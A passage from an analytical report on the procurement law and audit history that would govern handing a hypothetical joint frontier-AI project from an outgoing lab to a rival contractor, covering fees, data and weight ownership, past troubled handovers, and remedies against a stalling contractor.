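The outgoing lab in the invented AI project has $1.2 billion a year in reimbursable costs and earns a 6% fee, or $72 million. Over 90 days, about a quarter of a year, that comes to $300 million in costs and $18 million in ordinary fees.

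Training the rival's engineers costs extra. Suppose the lab moves 100 people from its other work to cover for the experienced staff while they teach. At $1 million a year each, they cost $25 million for the quarter. Another $5 million buys computer time for the rival's engineers to practise restarting a training run without endangering the real one.

| 90 days under each clause | Option to extend services | Continuity-of-services clause |
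|---|---|---|
| Running the project | $300 million | $300 million |
| Training the successor | none | $30 million |
| Lab's fee | $18 million | up to $18 million |
| Total | $318 million | up to $348 million |

The second column assumes that the project would reimburse running costs as part of the handover. That is reasonable, because the continuity clause requires the incumbent to keep the service at the required standard. But Walker described phase-out services as different in kind from the usual work, so the project and the lab could dispute $300 million. They would do better to settle this when they sign the contract.

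The fee limit is also ambiguous, because the clause caps the fee at a "pro rata portion" of the contract's fee without specifying whether the portion is based on time or cost. The table uses time, so the lab earns the same $18 million whether it trains the rival or carries on as before. If the portion is based on cost, the lab can earn 6% of the $30 million spent on training, or $1.8 million, for lending 100 people for three months and teaching a competitor how it works.

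Even the whole $18 million is small for a large company. It is 5% of the $360 million in fees that the lab earned over the five years. If the lab also had $20 billion a year in revenue from private customers, it would take in $18 million about every eight hours. A bonus on the OPM model could double the fee to $36 million, which is about sixteen hours of that revenue.

If a delay forced the project to keep the lab on for 21 months, the average for the bridge contracts that GAO examined closely, the lab would collect $126 million at its existing fee, seven times what it could earn from a 90-day handover.

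## What must be handed over, and what may be kept?

The continuity-of-services clause requires the outgoing contractor to help its successor, but it doesn't transfer ownership or grant a licence. Fermilab's *Clause I.92*, which copies the standard text, doesn't mention copyright, patents or trade secrets. A frontier lab could therefore train its successor's engineers faithfully and still leave them without the legal right to run the model.

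A successor's rights depend on other clauses, which must state whether the incumbent has to deliver an item and whether the agency may share it with the incumbent's competitors. Under Subpart 27.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a data rights clause covers only what each side may do with data. The contract must separately specify which data the contractor has to deliver. An agency can therefore have the right to copy a computer program for any purpose without ever receiving it.

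### Property and records

The rules on physical property are the simplest. Under the standard clause, FAR 52.245-1, the government keeps title to equipment it lends a contractor. If the contract reimburses costs, the government also gets title to equipment the contractor buys and charges directly to the contract, generally as soon as the vendor delivers it. On a fixed-price contract, the contractor usually keeps what it buys unless the contract lists the item as a deliverable. The invented AI project reimburses costs, so the government would keep a rack of processors the lab bought for the project when the lab left.

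The FAR's definition of government property excludes intellectual property and software, so the project could own every disk that holds a model and still have no right to run the model.

The FAR does little to give a successor the incumbent's working records. Its main rules on contractor records require firms to keep certain records for auditors to examine, usually for three years after final payment. An agency that wants incident reports or maintenance histories to pass to the next contractor generally has to ask for them in the contract.

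### Data and software

Outside the Defense Department, the usual clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014). It defines data as recorded information in any form, including software but not financial or management information. A model's weights therefore count as data. It is less clear whether they are software or a computer database, which the FAR treats as technical data. "Database" seems the better fit because weights are numbers rather than instructions, but a lab could argue otherwise. The rules on sharing differ somewhat between the two.

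The government gets *unlimited rights* in data that the contractor first produces in performing the contract. It may use, copy and disclose the data for any purpose and let others do the same, so the agency may give the data to a rival contractor. If the contractor gets permission to assert copyright in software it wrote for the contract, the government can no longer distribute that software to the public, but a successor working on the government's behalf can still copy and adapt it.

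Material that the contractor developed with its own money gets much more protection. The FAR calls it *limited rights data* or, for software, *restricted computer software*. Under the basic clause, the contractor may withhold this material if it identifies what it is withholding and supplies "form, fit, and function data" instead. For software, that means a description of what the program does and how well it must perform, without the source code or algorithms. Such a description would help an agency buy a replacement but wouldn't help a successor take over the original program.

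An agency can avoid this by adding optional paragraphs to the clause. Alternate II lets the contracting officer demand delivery of limited rights data, and Alternate III does the same for restricted software. Even with Alternate II, the agency may disclose limited rights data outside the government only for purposes that the contract lists. The FAR's suggested purposes include use by other contractors in the same government program, which should cover a successor. If the contract lists none, the agency may not give the data to a rival without the incumbent's permission.

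Alternate III lets the agency share restricted software with "support service contractors", who may use it on the computers for which the agency acquired it or on replacements. The clause doesn't define "support service contractors". An outgoing lab could argue that a rival taking over the whole operation isn't one, so an agency that expects a handover would do well to name the successor expressly.

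The Defense Department's categories depend more directly on who paid for development. Its *Rights in Technical Data* clause (2023) grants the government royalty-free, irrevocable licences of different breadths, and a companion clause covers software. If the government alone paid, it gets unlimited rights and may share the data or software with a rival contractor.

If both sides paid, the department normally gets *government-purpose rights*, a category the FAR lacks. The department may give the item to a rival for government work, including a new competition for the same contract, but the rival may not use it commercially. The rival normally has to accept confidentiality terms first. These rights usually become unlimited after five years, unless the parties agree on another period.

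If the contractor alone paid for development, the department gets limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software, and generally may not pass either to a rival without permission. There are exceptions for emergency repairs and for "covered Government support contractors". The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines the latter as firms that the government hires mainly for impartial advice on managing a program, so a successor operator wouldn't qualify. Service contractors may also use restricted software for a few narrow tasks, such as correcting faults, but not to run the operation.

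These categories should survive the current rewrite of the rules. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* cites the statutes it implements, which contain the funding test for technical data. The FAR's own data clauses are less settled. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* lists Part 27 among the proposals of September 18, 2026, which gave no date for final rules.

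Commercial software usually comes under the seller's own licence, which determines whether the agency may pass it to a rival. Civilian agencies can add FAR clause 52.227-19, which guarantees a few minimum rights, including the right to share the software with support service contractors. A notice in the Federal Register (2003), which proposed an earlier rewrite of Part 27, assumed that these arrangements would normally cover everything the government needs. That assumption is much more reasonable for a word processor, which the successor can buy for itself, than for a frontier model whose only seller has just lost the contract to a competitor. An agency that used the model over the internet may also never have had a copy to pass on.

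### When public and private work mix

A training run can combine the project's money with a lab's earlier work. Suppose the lab brings in a model it trained privately for $500 million, then spends $5 million of project money adapting it. The adapted weights are new, so the project would call them data first produced under the contract. But under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a minor modification of limited rights data stays limited rights data. The lab would argue that a modification costing 1% as much as the original model is minor, while the project might reply that it changed what the model can do. The rules don't specify whether to measure a modification by its cost, by how many weights changed or by its effect. If the project instead spent $500 million on further training, its case would be much stronger.

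Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government is treated as having unlimited rights in any data a contractor delivers without a restrictive marking. The contractor normally has six months to ask to add a marking it left off by mistake, but this can't undo a disclosure the agency has already made. A lab preparing a hurried handover would therefore have good reason to mark everything it might want to protect.

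An agency that thinks a marking is wrong must ask the contractor to justify it and allow 60 days for an answer. If the contractor defends the marking and the officer still rejects it, the agency must honor it for another 90 days, or until the case ends if the contractor sues. A lab that used its full 60 days could keep the data from a rival for at least 150 days, longer than the 90 days of help that the continuity clause provides. An optional inspection right, Alternate V, lets officials look at withheld data at the contractor's site to check the contractor's claim or evaluate its work, for up to three years after the agency has accepted all deliverables. This inspection right does not give the successor anything it can run.

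Agencies can avoid much of this by negotiating before they sign. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* notes that the interim Part 27 expressly authorizes specially negotiated terms for some kinds of work.

### How the Energy Department keeps a laboratory together

The Energy Department expects its laboratories to outlast the companies that run them. Under *970.5204-3 Access to and ownership of records* (2024), a clause in the department's management and operating contracts, the government owns every record that the contractor acquires or generates in performing the contract, with some exceptions. The contractor owns most of its personnel files, confidential company financial records, correspondence with its headquarters, most purchasing files, legal files and certain licensing papers.

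When the contract ends, the contractor must send the government's records wherever the contracting officer directs, possibly to the successor. On request, it must also provide originals or copies of the records it owns, which can also go to the successor. Read literally, this includes its legal files, though a contractor would presumably claim lawyer-client privilege. The Department of Energy's *970.0407-120 Access to and ownership of records* allows officers to negotiate contractor ownership only if the government keeps its full rights to inspect, copy and audit the records.

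The contractor must extend the records clause to subcontracts mainly when the work could expose people to radiation, asbestos or other hazardous materials. That makes sense at a nuclear site, where workers may need their exposure records decades later. But the clause would probably not cover a subcontractor that labels training data or maintains software, a gap that would matter to an AI project.

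The data clause goes further than its FAR equivalent. Under the Department of Energy's *970.5227-2 Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), the government *owns* the technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. It can require delivery at any time, and the contractor agrees to leave a copy at the facility. The on-site copy requirement may be the most useful of these terms in a difficult handover, because the successor doesn't have to wait for the incumbent to send anything.

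The clause also covers private material that the contractor specifically used in the work. The government gets a permanent licence to it, subject to restrictions if the contractor marks the material properly. Even with those markings, the department may share private data with other contractors in the same program. It may also share private software with service contractors, who may run it on the computers the department acquired it for or on their replacements. The successor could therefore keep using the outgoing operator's tools at the laboratory but couldn't take them back to its own business.

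The clause still leaves room for dispute. It lets the contractor withhold private data and software "unless otherwise provided", but it also entitles the government to delivery of whatever the contractor specifically used. The Department of Energy's *970.2704-2 Procedures* supports delivery because it says the clause secures access to technical data used in the work. The restrictions on private data also forbid using such data for manufacture. An outgoing lab might argue that using its weights to build a new model counts as manufacture, a reading the drafters presumably never considered.

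The same procedures recommend a better solution when the department's objectives would fail without a private technology. Officers should then consider obtaining a licence for third parties at the time of contracting. A frontier lab has much more reason to agree while it wants the contract than it would five years later. However, the department generally may not demand such licences from small businesses or nonprofits, which could matter if a nonprofit ran the project.

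The outgoing operator can still keep a copy. The data clause normally lets the contractor use what it produced for its own private purposes, subject to security and other restrictions. The main exception is uranium enrichment technology. If a joint AI project copied the clause unchanged, the outgoing lab could hand over the model the project paid for and still sell access to it. For sole control, the project would need to add frontier models to the exception.

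### Patents and licence income

The ordinary FAR patent clause leaves ownership of inventions with the contractor and gives the government a licence to use them. An incumbent would still find it hard to block a successor with a patent or copyright. Under Part 27 of the *FAR Overhaul*, if a contractor infringes a patent or copyright with the government's authorization or consent, the owner can sue only the government, and only for money, not for a court order to stop the work.

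This protection has limits that would affect an international project. It comes from a US statute, and officers may not use the standard authorization clause when a contractor both performs and delivers entirely outside the United States. The statute also does not cover trade secrets, which are probably the main protection for a lab's weights and training methods.

Energy Department laboratories can license inventions to companies. The department's *970.5227-3 Technology transfer mission* (2024) requires an outgoing operator to transfer its title to patents, licences, royalty accounts and shares in other companies, along with other intellectual property that arose at the laboratory, to the successor or the government, as the contracting officer directs. The officer can also direct unspent licence income to the successor. Unlike the general continuity clause, this one expressly covers termination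 as well as expiry.

The operator has to spend that income on research, education and similar work at the laboratory anyway. If net patent income exceeds 5% of the laboratory's budget in a year, 15% of the excess goes to the Treasury. If the invented project had an annual budget of $1.2 billion and earned $100 million from patents, the excess would be $40 million, so the Treasury would take $6 million and leave $94 million for the project's research. If the operator had spent $70 million of that when its contract ended, the other $24 million could go to its rival.

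An optional version exempts licensing that the contractor pays for entirely with private money, if another part of the contract covers that licensing and the government doesn't own the inventions. A frontier lab with its own patents would surely ask for this version.

### Deciding who owns what before the relationship ends

Many of the department's laboratories, including Fermilab and Jefferson Lab, are federally funded research and development centers, organizations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires the agreement with such a center, or the sponsor's own policies, to provide for orderly termination or nonrenewal, disposal of assets and settlement of liabilities. The parties must also define who is responsible for funding the center's assets, so that ownership can be determined readily and equitably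 when the relationship ends.

This rule makes the parties consider separation at the start, but it doesn't determine who keeps what. An agreement that left every model with the lab could satisfy it as long as the ownership was clear and equitable. The Department of Energy sets the details in its contracts. Under its *970.3501-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the contract itself serves as the sponsoring agreement and includes the appropriate termination clause.

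A sponsoring agreement can last at most five years before renewal, so the parties can update the list of assets at each renewal. That would be useful for AI, since a list from the first year might omit the tools that matter most in the fifth. The interim Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025) moves the rule to section 35.403 and covers termination of a center in 35.408.

### Does training include trade secrets?

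Know-how is harder to classify because much of it exists only in people's heads. The data clauses cover recorded information, so they don't give the government rights in an engineer's unwritten knowledge of why a training run keeps failing. The standard clause covers that knowledge mainly through the contractor's promise of "phase-in training," but it doesn't specify whether the training must include trade secrets or privately developed methods.

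The government can reasonably argue that the contractor must teach its successor the private methods it uses. By signing the clause, the contractor accepted that it might have to teach a competitor, and the government pays for the help. Instruction that left out those methods might be useless. For example, if the contractor built a private system for recovering failed training runs, an engineer who had never learned to use it could hardly take over the run.

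The data rules offer some further support. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government gets unlimited rights in delivered manuals and training material for operating or routinely maintaining items the contractor supplies under the contract. The rule applies even if the contractor wrote the manual at its own expense, but it doesn't cover restricted software itself. The drafters evidently thought the buyer of a machine should be free to have someone else operate it.

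The contractor would answer that a general promise to train can't cancel a specific right to withhold private data. Otherwise, an agency that had failed to include Alternate II or III could get the same data through training, without the restrictions those paragraphs impose. The old FAR also told agencies to protect proprietary data, partly because good firms might otherwise avoid government work. The overhaul removed that policy statement from Part 27, but the right to withhold in the contract clause doesn't depend on it.

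A trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner reveals it freely, so the contractor could at least insist that the successor sign a confidentiality agreement. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government owes compensation, but that it owed none when a company had submitted data knowing that the law allowed officials to disclose them. A project would therefore be much safer with a contract that explicitly requires the contractor to teach its private methods than with an argument about what "training" implies.

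There seems to be no leading ruling on what the training must cover. Neither the Arko nor the ITT decision dealt with it.

The contractor seems to have the stronger case for withholding methods that the successor doesn't need, such as how it plans to train its next commercial model. The government's case seems stronger when it wants to know how to operate what the contractor has to hand over. A court could reasonably require the contractor to teach the successor how to restart a training run and interpret its alarms without making it explain how it invented the underlying method. This compromise fails if nobody can continue the run without knowing the method, which might well be true of a half-trained frontier model.

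The Energy Department's clauses don't resolve this either, since they cover records, data and inventions. Its laboratories depend heavily on staff staying on under the new operator, and a frontier lab would have reason to resist its own staff moving to a successor.

### The invented lab's assets

The table compares two ways that the joint project might have hired the lab. Under the commercial licence, the lab uses its own standard terms, and the project has not negotiated extra rights or arranged escrow for the weights. Under the management and operating contract, the project has adopted the Energy Department's clauses unchanged, and the lab has marked its private material correctly. Actual commercial terms vary. The entries on private weights and tools under the Energy Department's clauses are the least certain, because the drafters didn't have AI models in mind.

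| Asset | Commercial licence | Management and operating contract |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained with project money | The lab usually keeps them, and the project may use them only as the licence allows. | The project owns them and may give them to the rival. The lab may normally keep using a copy. |
| Weights the lab brought in | The lab keeps them. | The lab still owns them, but the rival can probably use them for the project. |
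| Training code | The lab keeps it. | The project owns code written for it. The rival may run the lab's older code on the project's computers. |
| Training data | The project keeps what it supplied, and the lab keeps the rest. | The project owns data created for it. Data from other companies remain subject to their terms. |
| Logs | The lab keeps them unless the contract makes them deliverable. | The project owns them, and a copy stays on site. |
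| Evaluation sets (tests of what a model can do) | The lab keeps its own. | The project owns tests written for it. The rival can probably use the lab's private tests for project work. |
| Internal tools | The lab keeps them. | The rival may run private tools that the lab specifically used for the project, on the project's computers. The lab keeps the rest. |

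## How have handovers gone in practice?

When handovers have gone badly, auditors have often found that the agency planned poorly or the successor wasn't ready, and seldom that the outgoing contractor refused to help. The best-documented examples come from military health insurance, Medicare, the federal telephone networks and police training in Afghanistan.

### Military health insurance

TRICARE insures American service members, retired personnel and their families. The Defense Health Agency hires regional contractors to run it, and they build networks of civilian doctors, handle referrals and pay claims.

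The Military Health System's *TRICARE Operations Manual 6010.62-M* (2021) sets much more specific duties for the outgoing contractor than the standard continuity-of-services clause does. The outgoing and incoming contractors must attend a five-day meeting with the agency within 15 days of the award. The outgoing contractor brings a draft phase-out plan and names one manager responsible for the handover. If the agency rejects the plan, the contractor has 15 days to revise it. Starting 20 days after the meeting, it reports weekly on its inventories and progress. It must also give the successor its current agreements with military hospitals within 30 days of the award.

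The successor must show that it is ready, which the standard clause does not require. It tests itself in eight areas, including claims, referrals and provider networks, and the agency then does its own checks. If the agency finds a weakness, the successor has ten days to submit a plan to fix it.

Three successive handovers in TRICARE's West Region had problems, even with the nine to twelve months that GAO describes as the usual transition period.

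UnitedHealthcare replaced TriWest as a Tricare contractor in 2013. Military.com's *Many Tricare Beneficiaries to Get New Contractors in 2017* (2016) reports GAO's finding that officials had not made sure the two firms were using the same version of the transition guidance, then left them to sort out most of the resulting problems. The officials told GAO that they couldn't hold UnitedHealthcare accountable until it had missed a requirement. GAO disagreed, and found that they had enough power to check on the company's preparations but hadn't used it.

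Health Net Federal Services replaced UnitedHealthcare at the start of 2018. It asked for UnitedHealthcare's older data, and without them it struggled to answer questions from patients and clinics about referrals. According to Military.com's *Thousands of Tricare Beneficiaries Lost Coverage During Contractor Changes* (2019), the agency turned down the request because UnitedHealthcare wouldn't have had time to supply the data before the changeover. UnitedHealthcare itself doesn't seem to have refused to provide them. There might have been time if the agency had decided earlier which data Health Net would get.

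GAO advised the Defense Health Agency to define its data-sharing requirements so that the current contractors would not withhold information from the winners of the next contracts, according to Air Force Times' *Bungled 2017 Tricare contract transition largely the Defense Health Agency's fault* (2019).

TriWest won the West Region back and took over from Health Net in January 2025. The agency redrew the regional boundaries at the same time, which shifted more than 1.5 million people in six states to a different region, according to the Military Officers Association of America, or MOAA (2025). MOAA's *TRICARE Contract Changeover* reports that six months later TriWest was still building a working network of doctors, and that officials had waived some rules to help patients get care. The Military Times opinion piece *It's time for a reckoning at Defense Health Agency over Tricare* (2025) describes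 disabled children whose therapy stopped abruptly, and blames the agency for failing to learn from the previous handover.

MOAA campaigns for military families and the other account is an opinion piece, so neither is as reliable as an audit. But a successor mostly has to build its own network of doctors, because the outgoing contractor can supply a list of them but can't sign contracts with them for its rival.

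### Medicare claims

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays companies to process claims from doctors and hospitals. In the late 2000s it was replacing 51 of these contractors with 19 new ones. GAO's *Medicare Contracting Reform* (2010) examined six of the changes, which took four to ten months, or about seven on average.

The outgoing contractors had to transfer their data and records. They also had to work through their backlogs, to leave their successors as little unfinished work as possible, and report their progress to CMS weekly and monthly.

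One successor expected to inherit about 15,000 appeals against denied claims but received more than 46,500, of which 25,000 were at least 30 days old. It took a year to start meeting its deadlines for appeals. Another received about 13,000 appeals, twice what it had expected, including 2,000 that the outgoing contractor had never entered in the computer system. In a third region, where the standard for call waits was 60 seconds, an organization of health care providers told GAO that a month after the changeover, callers were waiting almost 40 minutes on average.

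GAO criticized CMS for underestimating the backlogs despite those reports, but also found that the outgoing contractors had not cut their appeals to the target levels. CMS answered that these contractors had technically met its timeliness rules for most of the transition. A contractor can likewise comply with the continuity-of-services clause and still leave a backlog.

CMS also paid the outgoing contractors bonuses to stay until the end, because their old contracts allowed them to quit and officials worried that some would leave before their successors were ready. By July 2009 CMS had promised or paid about $5 million to 15 contractors. Every contractor that applied got a bonus. None of the money depended on clearing a backlog, so the bonuses gave contractors little reason to finish the work. One bonus went to a contractor in a region where the successor inherited more appeals than expected.

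Other problems came from CMS's timing, not the outgoing contractors' attitude. CMS changed contractors while also introducing new identification numbers for doctors and hospitals, who couldn't be paid without one. One successor inherited about 27,000 unprocessed enrollment applications, and more than 1,600 providers and group practices reported payment delays of six months or longer. GAO had advised CMS in 2005 to allow more time, but CMS declined.

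Some successors also received too many records. Two contractors had to sort through more than 100,000 boxes of paper files. One of them put the cost of sorting and moving its boxes at $11 million, and thought nobody was likely to need them. A duty to hand over "all records" can make the useful ones hard to find, which could easily happen with the logs of a large AI training run.

CMS's *Workload Closeout Handbook for Medicare Administrative Contractors* (2012) draws on more than 30 years of Medicare contractor handovers and assigns separate officials to monitor the outgoing contractor and the successor. The updated version, CMS's *Medicare Administrative Contractor Workload Transition Handbook* (2017), has the outgoing contractor submit a detailed plan within 15 days of the first joint meeting, along with workload figures for the previous year. The successor must process test claims from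 receipt to payment before CMS lets it take over. Under CMS's *Contract Administrative Requirements* (2007), the outgoing contractor must help after its contract is terminated as well as after it expires. The standard federal clause leaves it unclear whether a contractor must help after a termination.

CMS leaves the outgoing contractor a good deal of control. The contractor has the "sole prerogative" over access to its offices, though CMS strongly recommends that it let the successor visit. CMS generally doesn't make the contractor release proprietary documents, but the contractor must explain the reasoning behind its automatic claims checks, even if it regards its processing instructions as secret. If the two firms can't agree on a request for information, the contracting officer decides.

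In its 2017 handbook, CMS warns that an outgoing contractor's willingness to share some kinds of information may depend on whether it has other Medicare contracts, plans to compete for more, or is leaving the program. CMS also expects the outgoing staff to be less motivated and to leave faster. The agency has decades of experience, and its warning suggests that a contractor's future business affects how much help it gives, even under detailed rules.

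Earlier Medicare handovers were often simpler because the successor kept the outgoing contractor's staff and equipment. Handovers at the nuclear weapons laboratories work in much the same way, as most employees stay when the management changes.

### The federal telephone networks

GSA has moved federal agencies to new telephone and data contracts three times since 1998, and each move ran late. The outgoing vendors' main duty was to keep the old services working until the agencies had replaced them.

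GAO estimated that delays in the first move cost $74 million in missed savings. The second, to the Networx contracts, began in 2007 and finished 33 months late. Federal News Network's *Transition to Networx telecom contract cost $395M more than planned* puts the cost at $329 million in savings that agencies missed by staying on the older contract, plus $66.4 million that GSA spent to keep the transition going. GAO attributed the delay to the complexity of the process, weak planning and agencies' loss of telecommunications expertise.

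The third move ended more than three years after its revised deadline. From October 2022 to December 2025, vendors billed the six agencies GAO studied a total of about $1.84 billion for services on the old contracts. That total isn't the cost of the delay, because the agencies would have had to pay for replacement services anyway.

Officials at the six agencies gave GAO 21 reasons for the delay. Five agencies complained about the new vendors' performance, and four blamed their own management decisions. At the Department of Homeland Security, officials said one vendor processed changes on paper forms, so moving a service took six or seven months even when it needed no new equipment. They also said three companies held most of the orders and couldn't keep up. An agency that replaced a poor performer would probably have had to hire another overstretched company.

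Refusal by an outgoing vendor was not among the ten most common reasons. But the largest telephone companies held both old and new contracts, so it is hard to tell whether a company was unwilling to give up the old service or not ready to provide the new one. A company that was slow to install the new service could keep charging for the old one, sometimes at a higher price. GAO didn't list deliberate delay as a reason, but the contracts did little to discourage it.

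GSA eventually announced that the last of the old services would end in May 2026 whether or not an agency had a replacement. All six agencies finished at about that time. A firm deadline may have worked where several movable ones had not. However, GSA doesn't know whether any of the agencies lost service, because vendors don't have to tell it whether a replacement is working before they disconnect the old line.

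### Police training in Afghanistan

The Afghan police training case shows that a handover can fail even when the outgoing contractor has almost no reason to obstruct it. In 2009 the State and Defense Departments agreed to move management of the training from State to Defense. DynCorp, the main contractor under State, protested Defense's plan for choosing a new contractor. GAO upheld the protest, and Defense had to start again. In December 2010 DynCorp won the new contract, worth more than $1 billion.

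DynCorp was both an outgoing contractor and the successor. MPRI, which advised officials at the Afghan interior ministry, and U.S. Training Center, which trained the border police, were also handing over work. DynCorp had 120 days, until April 29, 2011, to become fully operational.

The Inspectors General of the Departments of State and Defense reported in *Afghan National Police Training Program* (2011) that 428 of the 728 trainers and mentors were not in place when the transition period ended. The Department of Defense kept one of the outgoing contracts running until the end of September and reduced the fee that DynCorp could earn for the transition. In the invented AI project, a rival with the same share of its staff in place would have about 165 of the 400 people it needed.

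The inspectors general put much of the blame on the two departments. Officials had promised a comprehensive transition plan and a written agreement between the departments, but produced neither. Defense gave DynCorp a single vague page of requirements for taking over the work, while State gave it seven detailed pages for winding down the same work. DynCorp offered to write one plan for both jobs if the departments could agree on what they wanted, but they could not agree at a meeting in January 2011. Defense approved DynCorp's takeover plan 27 days into the 120. State approved the site-closure plan eight days after closures were due to begin.

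DynCorp was both the outgoing and the incoming contractor at the sites where it was already working, so an incumbent's unwillingness to share information can't explain the delay there. Two departments of the same government failed to agree on a list of requirements. A joint AI project run by several governments could have the same trouble.

Relations with U.S. Training Center were more awkward. Its contract included the continuity-of-services clause, but the contracting officer never invoked it. An official said the government therefore couldn't make the company provide its employees' contact details. Defense had also decided not to ask the company for a plan until after approving DynCorp's, so DynCorp had to draw up a schedule for the border police sites while knowing little about them.

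The contracting officer eventually ordered a plan in a notice that partly terminated the contract, and the outgoing contractor delivered it 46 days into the transition. The contractor pointed out that DynCorp was going to count equipment at the sites just as new students were arriving, a chaotic time for the staff, and the two firms changed the schedule together. The outgoing contractor had useful knowledge and shared it fairly quickly once asked.

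The inspectors general thought the firms could have started working together earlier if the officer had used the clause. That seems right, but U.S. Training Center's task order didn't expire until September 2011, so even a prompt notice might have led to an argument about whether the clause applied yet.

### An exit schedule in court

Commercial outsourcing contracts often have a schedule devoted to exit. In AstraZeneca v IBM (2011), the High Court in London interpreted one. IBM supplied IT services to AstraZeneca, a drug company, and the two disagreed about what IBM had to keep providing as the relationship ended, and on what terms.

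A dispute of this kind can arise in good faith, when a supplier accepts that it owes help but disagrees about how much. The disagreement is likely to be worse when the supplier uses the same equipment for several customers, because it can't leave the equipment behind. A frontier lab would have that problem if it ran the project's models in its own data centers, but mostly not if it worked on the project's computers. A court can settle what the contract means, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a 90-day handover.

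The UK government has tried to answer more of these questions in advance. Its Model Services Contract, a template for large and complex service contracts, includes an exit schedule that applies to early termination as well as expiry. The supplier must produce an exit plan within the first few months, keep it up to date, and maintain a register of the equipment and subcontracts it uses for the service. If the supplier and the department can't agree on the plan, they use the contract's ordinary dispute resolution procedure. The US clause leaves the plan until the end of the contract and provides no way to resolve a disagreement over it.

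The British plan must cover ordinary and emergency exits separately. For an emergency, the supplier must assume that it may be unable to give all the help it normally would. The US clause has no equivalent, though an agency is most likely to need such a plan when a contractor collapses or leaves in a hurry.

During the exit, the supplier must train its replacement, answer reasonable questions and give access to people who have designed or run the service. British employment law also helps, because employees assigned to a service that changes hands usually move to the new supplier on their existing terms, unless they object. The US clause leaves such moves to negotiation.

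The template deals directly with several of the failures that American auditors found, especially late planning. But it records what its drafters expected to go wrong, and departments can change it or fail to enforce it. An exit plan is also of little use if nobody has read it since the first year. The template therefore doesn't prove that British handovers go better.

### Which cause is most common

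Poor preparation by the agency is the most common cause of troubled handovers in the American cases. GAO or the inspectors general found it in the TRICARE handovers of 2013 and 2018, in Medicare, in the telephone moves and in Afghanistan. The second most common cause is an unready successor, and the clearest example is DynCorp's missing trainers. The two causes are often connected, because a successor can't prepare properly if the agency gives it the wrong workload figures.

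Outgoing contractors clearly contributed to the problems in Medicare, where some left larger backlogs than they were supposed to. U.S. Training Center was slow to help in Afghanistan, mostly because officials were slow to ask. I don't see an outright refusal in any of these cases.

These cases are better evidence of why handovers fail than of how often they fail, because auditors tend to investigate after something has gone wrong. GAO also chose the six agencies in its latest telephone review partly because they still had a lot left to move in September 2024, so we can't infer from their delays how late the typical agency was.

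The Medicare review is less affected, because GAO chose six of the ten contracts that CMS had awarded by June 2008 to vary in region, workload and difficulty. Three of the six successors inherited unexpectedly large backlogs of appeals. That share is worrying, but the sample is small and CMS was reorganizing the whole system at the time. TRICARE should eventually provide better evidence because, according to MOAA, Congress now requires GAO to review every change of contractor there.

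The audits may also understate how often incumbents deliberately delay handovers. GAO and inspectors general mainly examine government agencies, so they look for decisions that officials could have made differently. A contractor can also stall without refusing anything, by sending junior people to meetings and taking two weeks over each answer. An auditor who reads the file later will probably conclude that the company was short of staff, which may well also be true.

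Most of these incumbents also had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. All the new Medicare contracts that CMS had awarded by September 2009 went to organizations that had worked for Medicare before. TriWest lost its TRICARE region in 2013 and regained it twelve years later. The rarity of refusals in these audits is therefore only weak evidence of how a frontier lab with mostly private customers would behave.

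## What can a government do if the contractor refuses or stalls?

A contractor that refuses to train its successor, or does so too slowly, may be breaching the continuity-of-services clause. The agency can withhold payment, claim damages, give the contractor a poor rating or, at the extreme, bar it from federal work. These penalties have little effect on a contractor that wants little from the government. An order to do the work would not depend on what the contractor wants, but courts rarely order anyone to perform services. It is also unclear how far the President could go under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise certain orders.

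### Money, ratings and exclusion

The quickest response is not to pay. An agency owes nothing for training it hasn't received, and it can generally deduct any damages the contractor owes from what it owes the contractor on other federal contracts.

At the end of a contract, though, the agency may be holding very little of the contractor's money. The standard FAR clause for fixed-fee contracts lets the contracting officer withhold 15% of the fee or $100,000, whichever is less. In the invented AI project, 15% of the lab's $360 million fee would be $54 million, so the reserve would be only $100,000. The project would also owe the lab about $100 million for each month's running costs, and withholding that would put pressure on the lab. But the lab would have earned that money by keeping the models running, so a project that withheld it over a dispute about training might itself be in breach,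 which could give the lab a reason to stop work.

To claim damages, an agency must follow the Contract Disputes Act, a 1978 statute that covers most federal procurement contracts. The contracting officer issues a written decision stating what the contractor owes and why. The contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. If it does neither, the decision becomes final and the government can collect.

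Appeals are slow compared with a handover. Arko's dispute over two months of guard duty in 2005 ended in 2009. The contractor has to keep performing during an appeal, as Fluor did. This requirement helps against a firm that openly contests its duties, but it helps less against one that stalls, because that firm will say it is already performing.

Damages cover the extra costs that the breach caused. Suppose the outgoing lab won't explain how to restart the half-trained model, and the rival takes three months to work it out while the project spends $300 million. If the lab shows that even a well-taught newcomer would have needed two months, the project can recover only about $100 million. That is still more than five times the $18 million fee for the 90 days, so the prospect of damages could deter a lab that expected to lose the case. But commercial contracts often exclude indirect losses,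 and a lab hired on its own terms would argue that the cost of a rival's delay is indirect. A lab that billed for training it never gave could also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim.

A poor rating has no immediate effect on the contractor. Agencies record ratings in a shared database and consult them when choosing among later bidders, normally for three years after the work ends. Even a frontier lab that wants more federal work may not worry much, because an agency that wants a frontier model has few suppliers to choose from and may buy from a badly rated one anyway.

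Debarment, the harshest of these remedies, excludes a firm from new federal contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. The FAR's grounds for it include willful failure to perform a contract. Suspension is a faster, temporary exclusion while an investigation or legal case proceeds. Its listed grounds mostly concern fraud and other dishonesty, so debarment fits an uncooperative incumbent better.

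Officials may suspend or debar a lab only to protect the government, not to punish it, so a lab could try to avoid either by replacing the managers responsible. Once an agency has debarred the lab, it can no longer use the threat of debarment, and the lab has even less reason to send anyone to the training sessions. The government may also still need the lab. Existing contracts can continue after a debarment, but agencies generally can't extend them without a written justification from a senior official.

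### Proving that a contractor stalled

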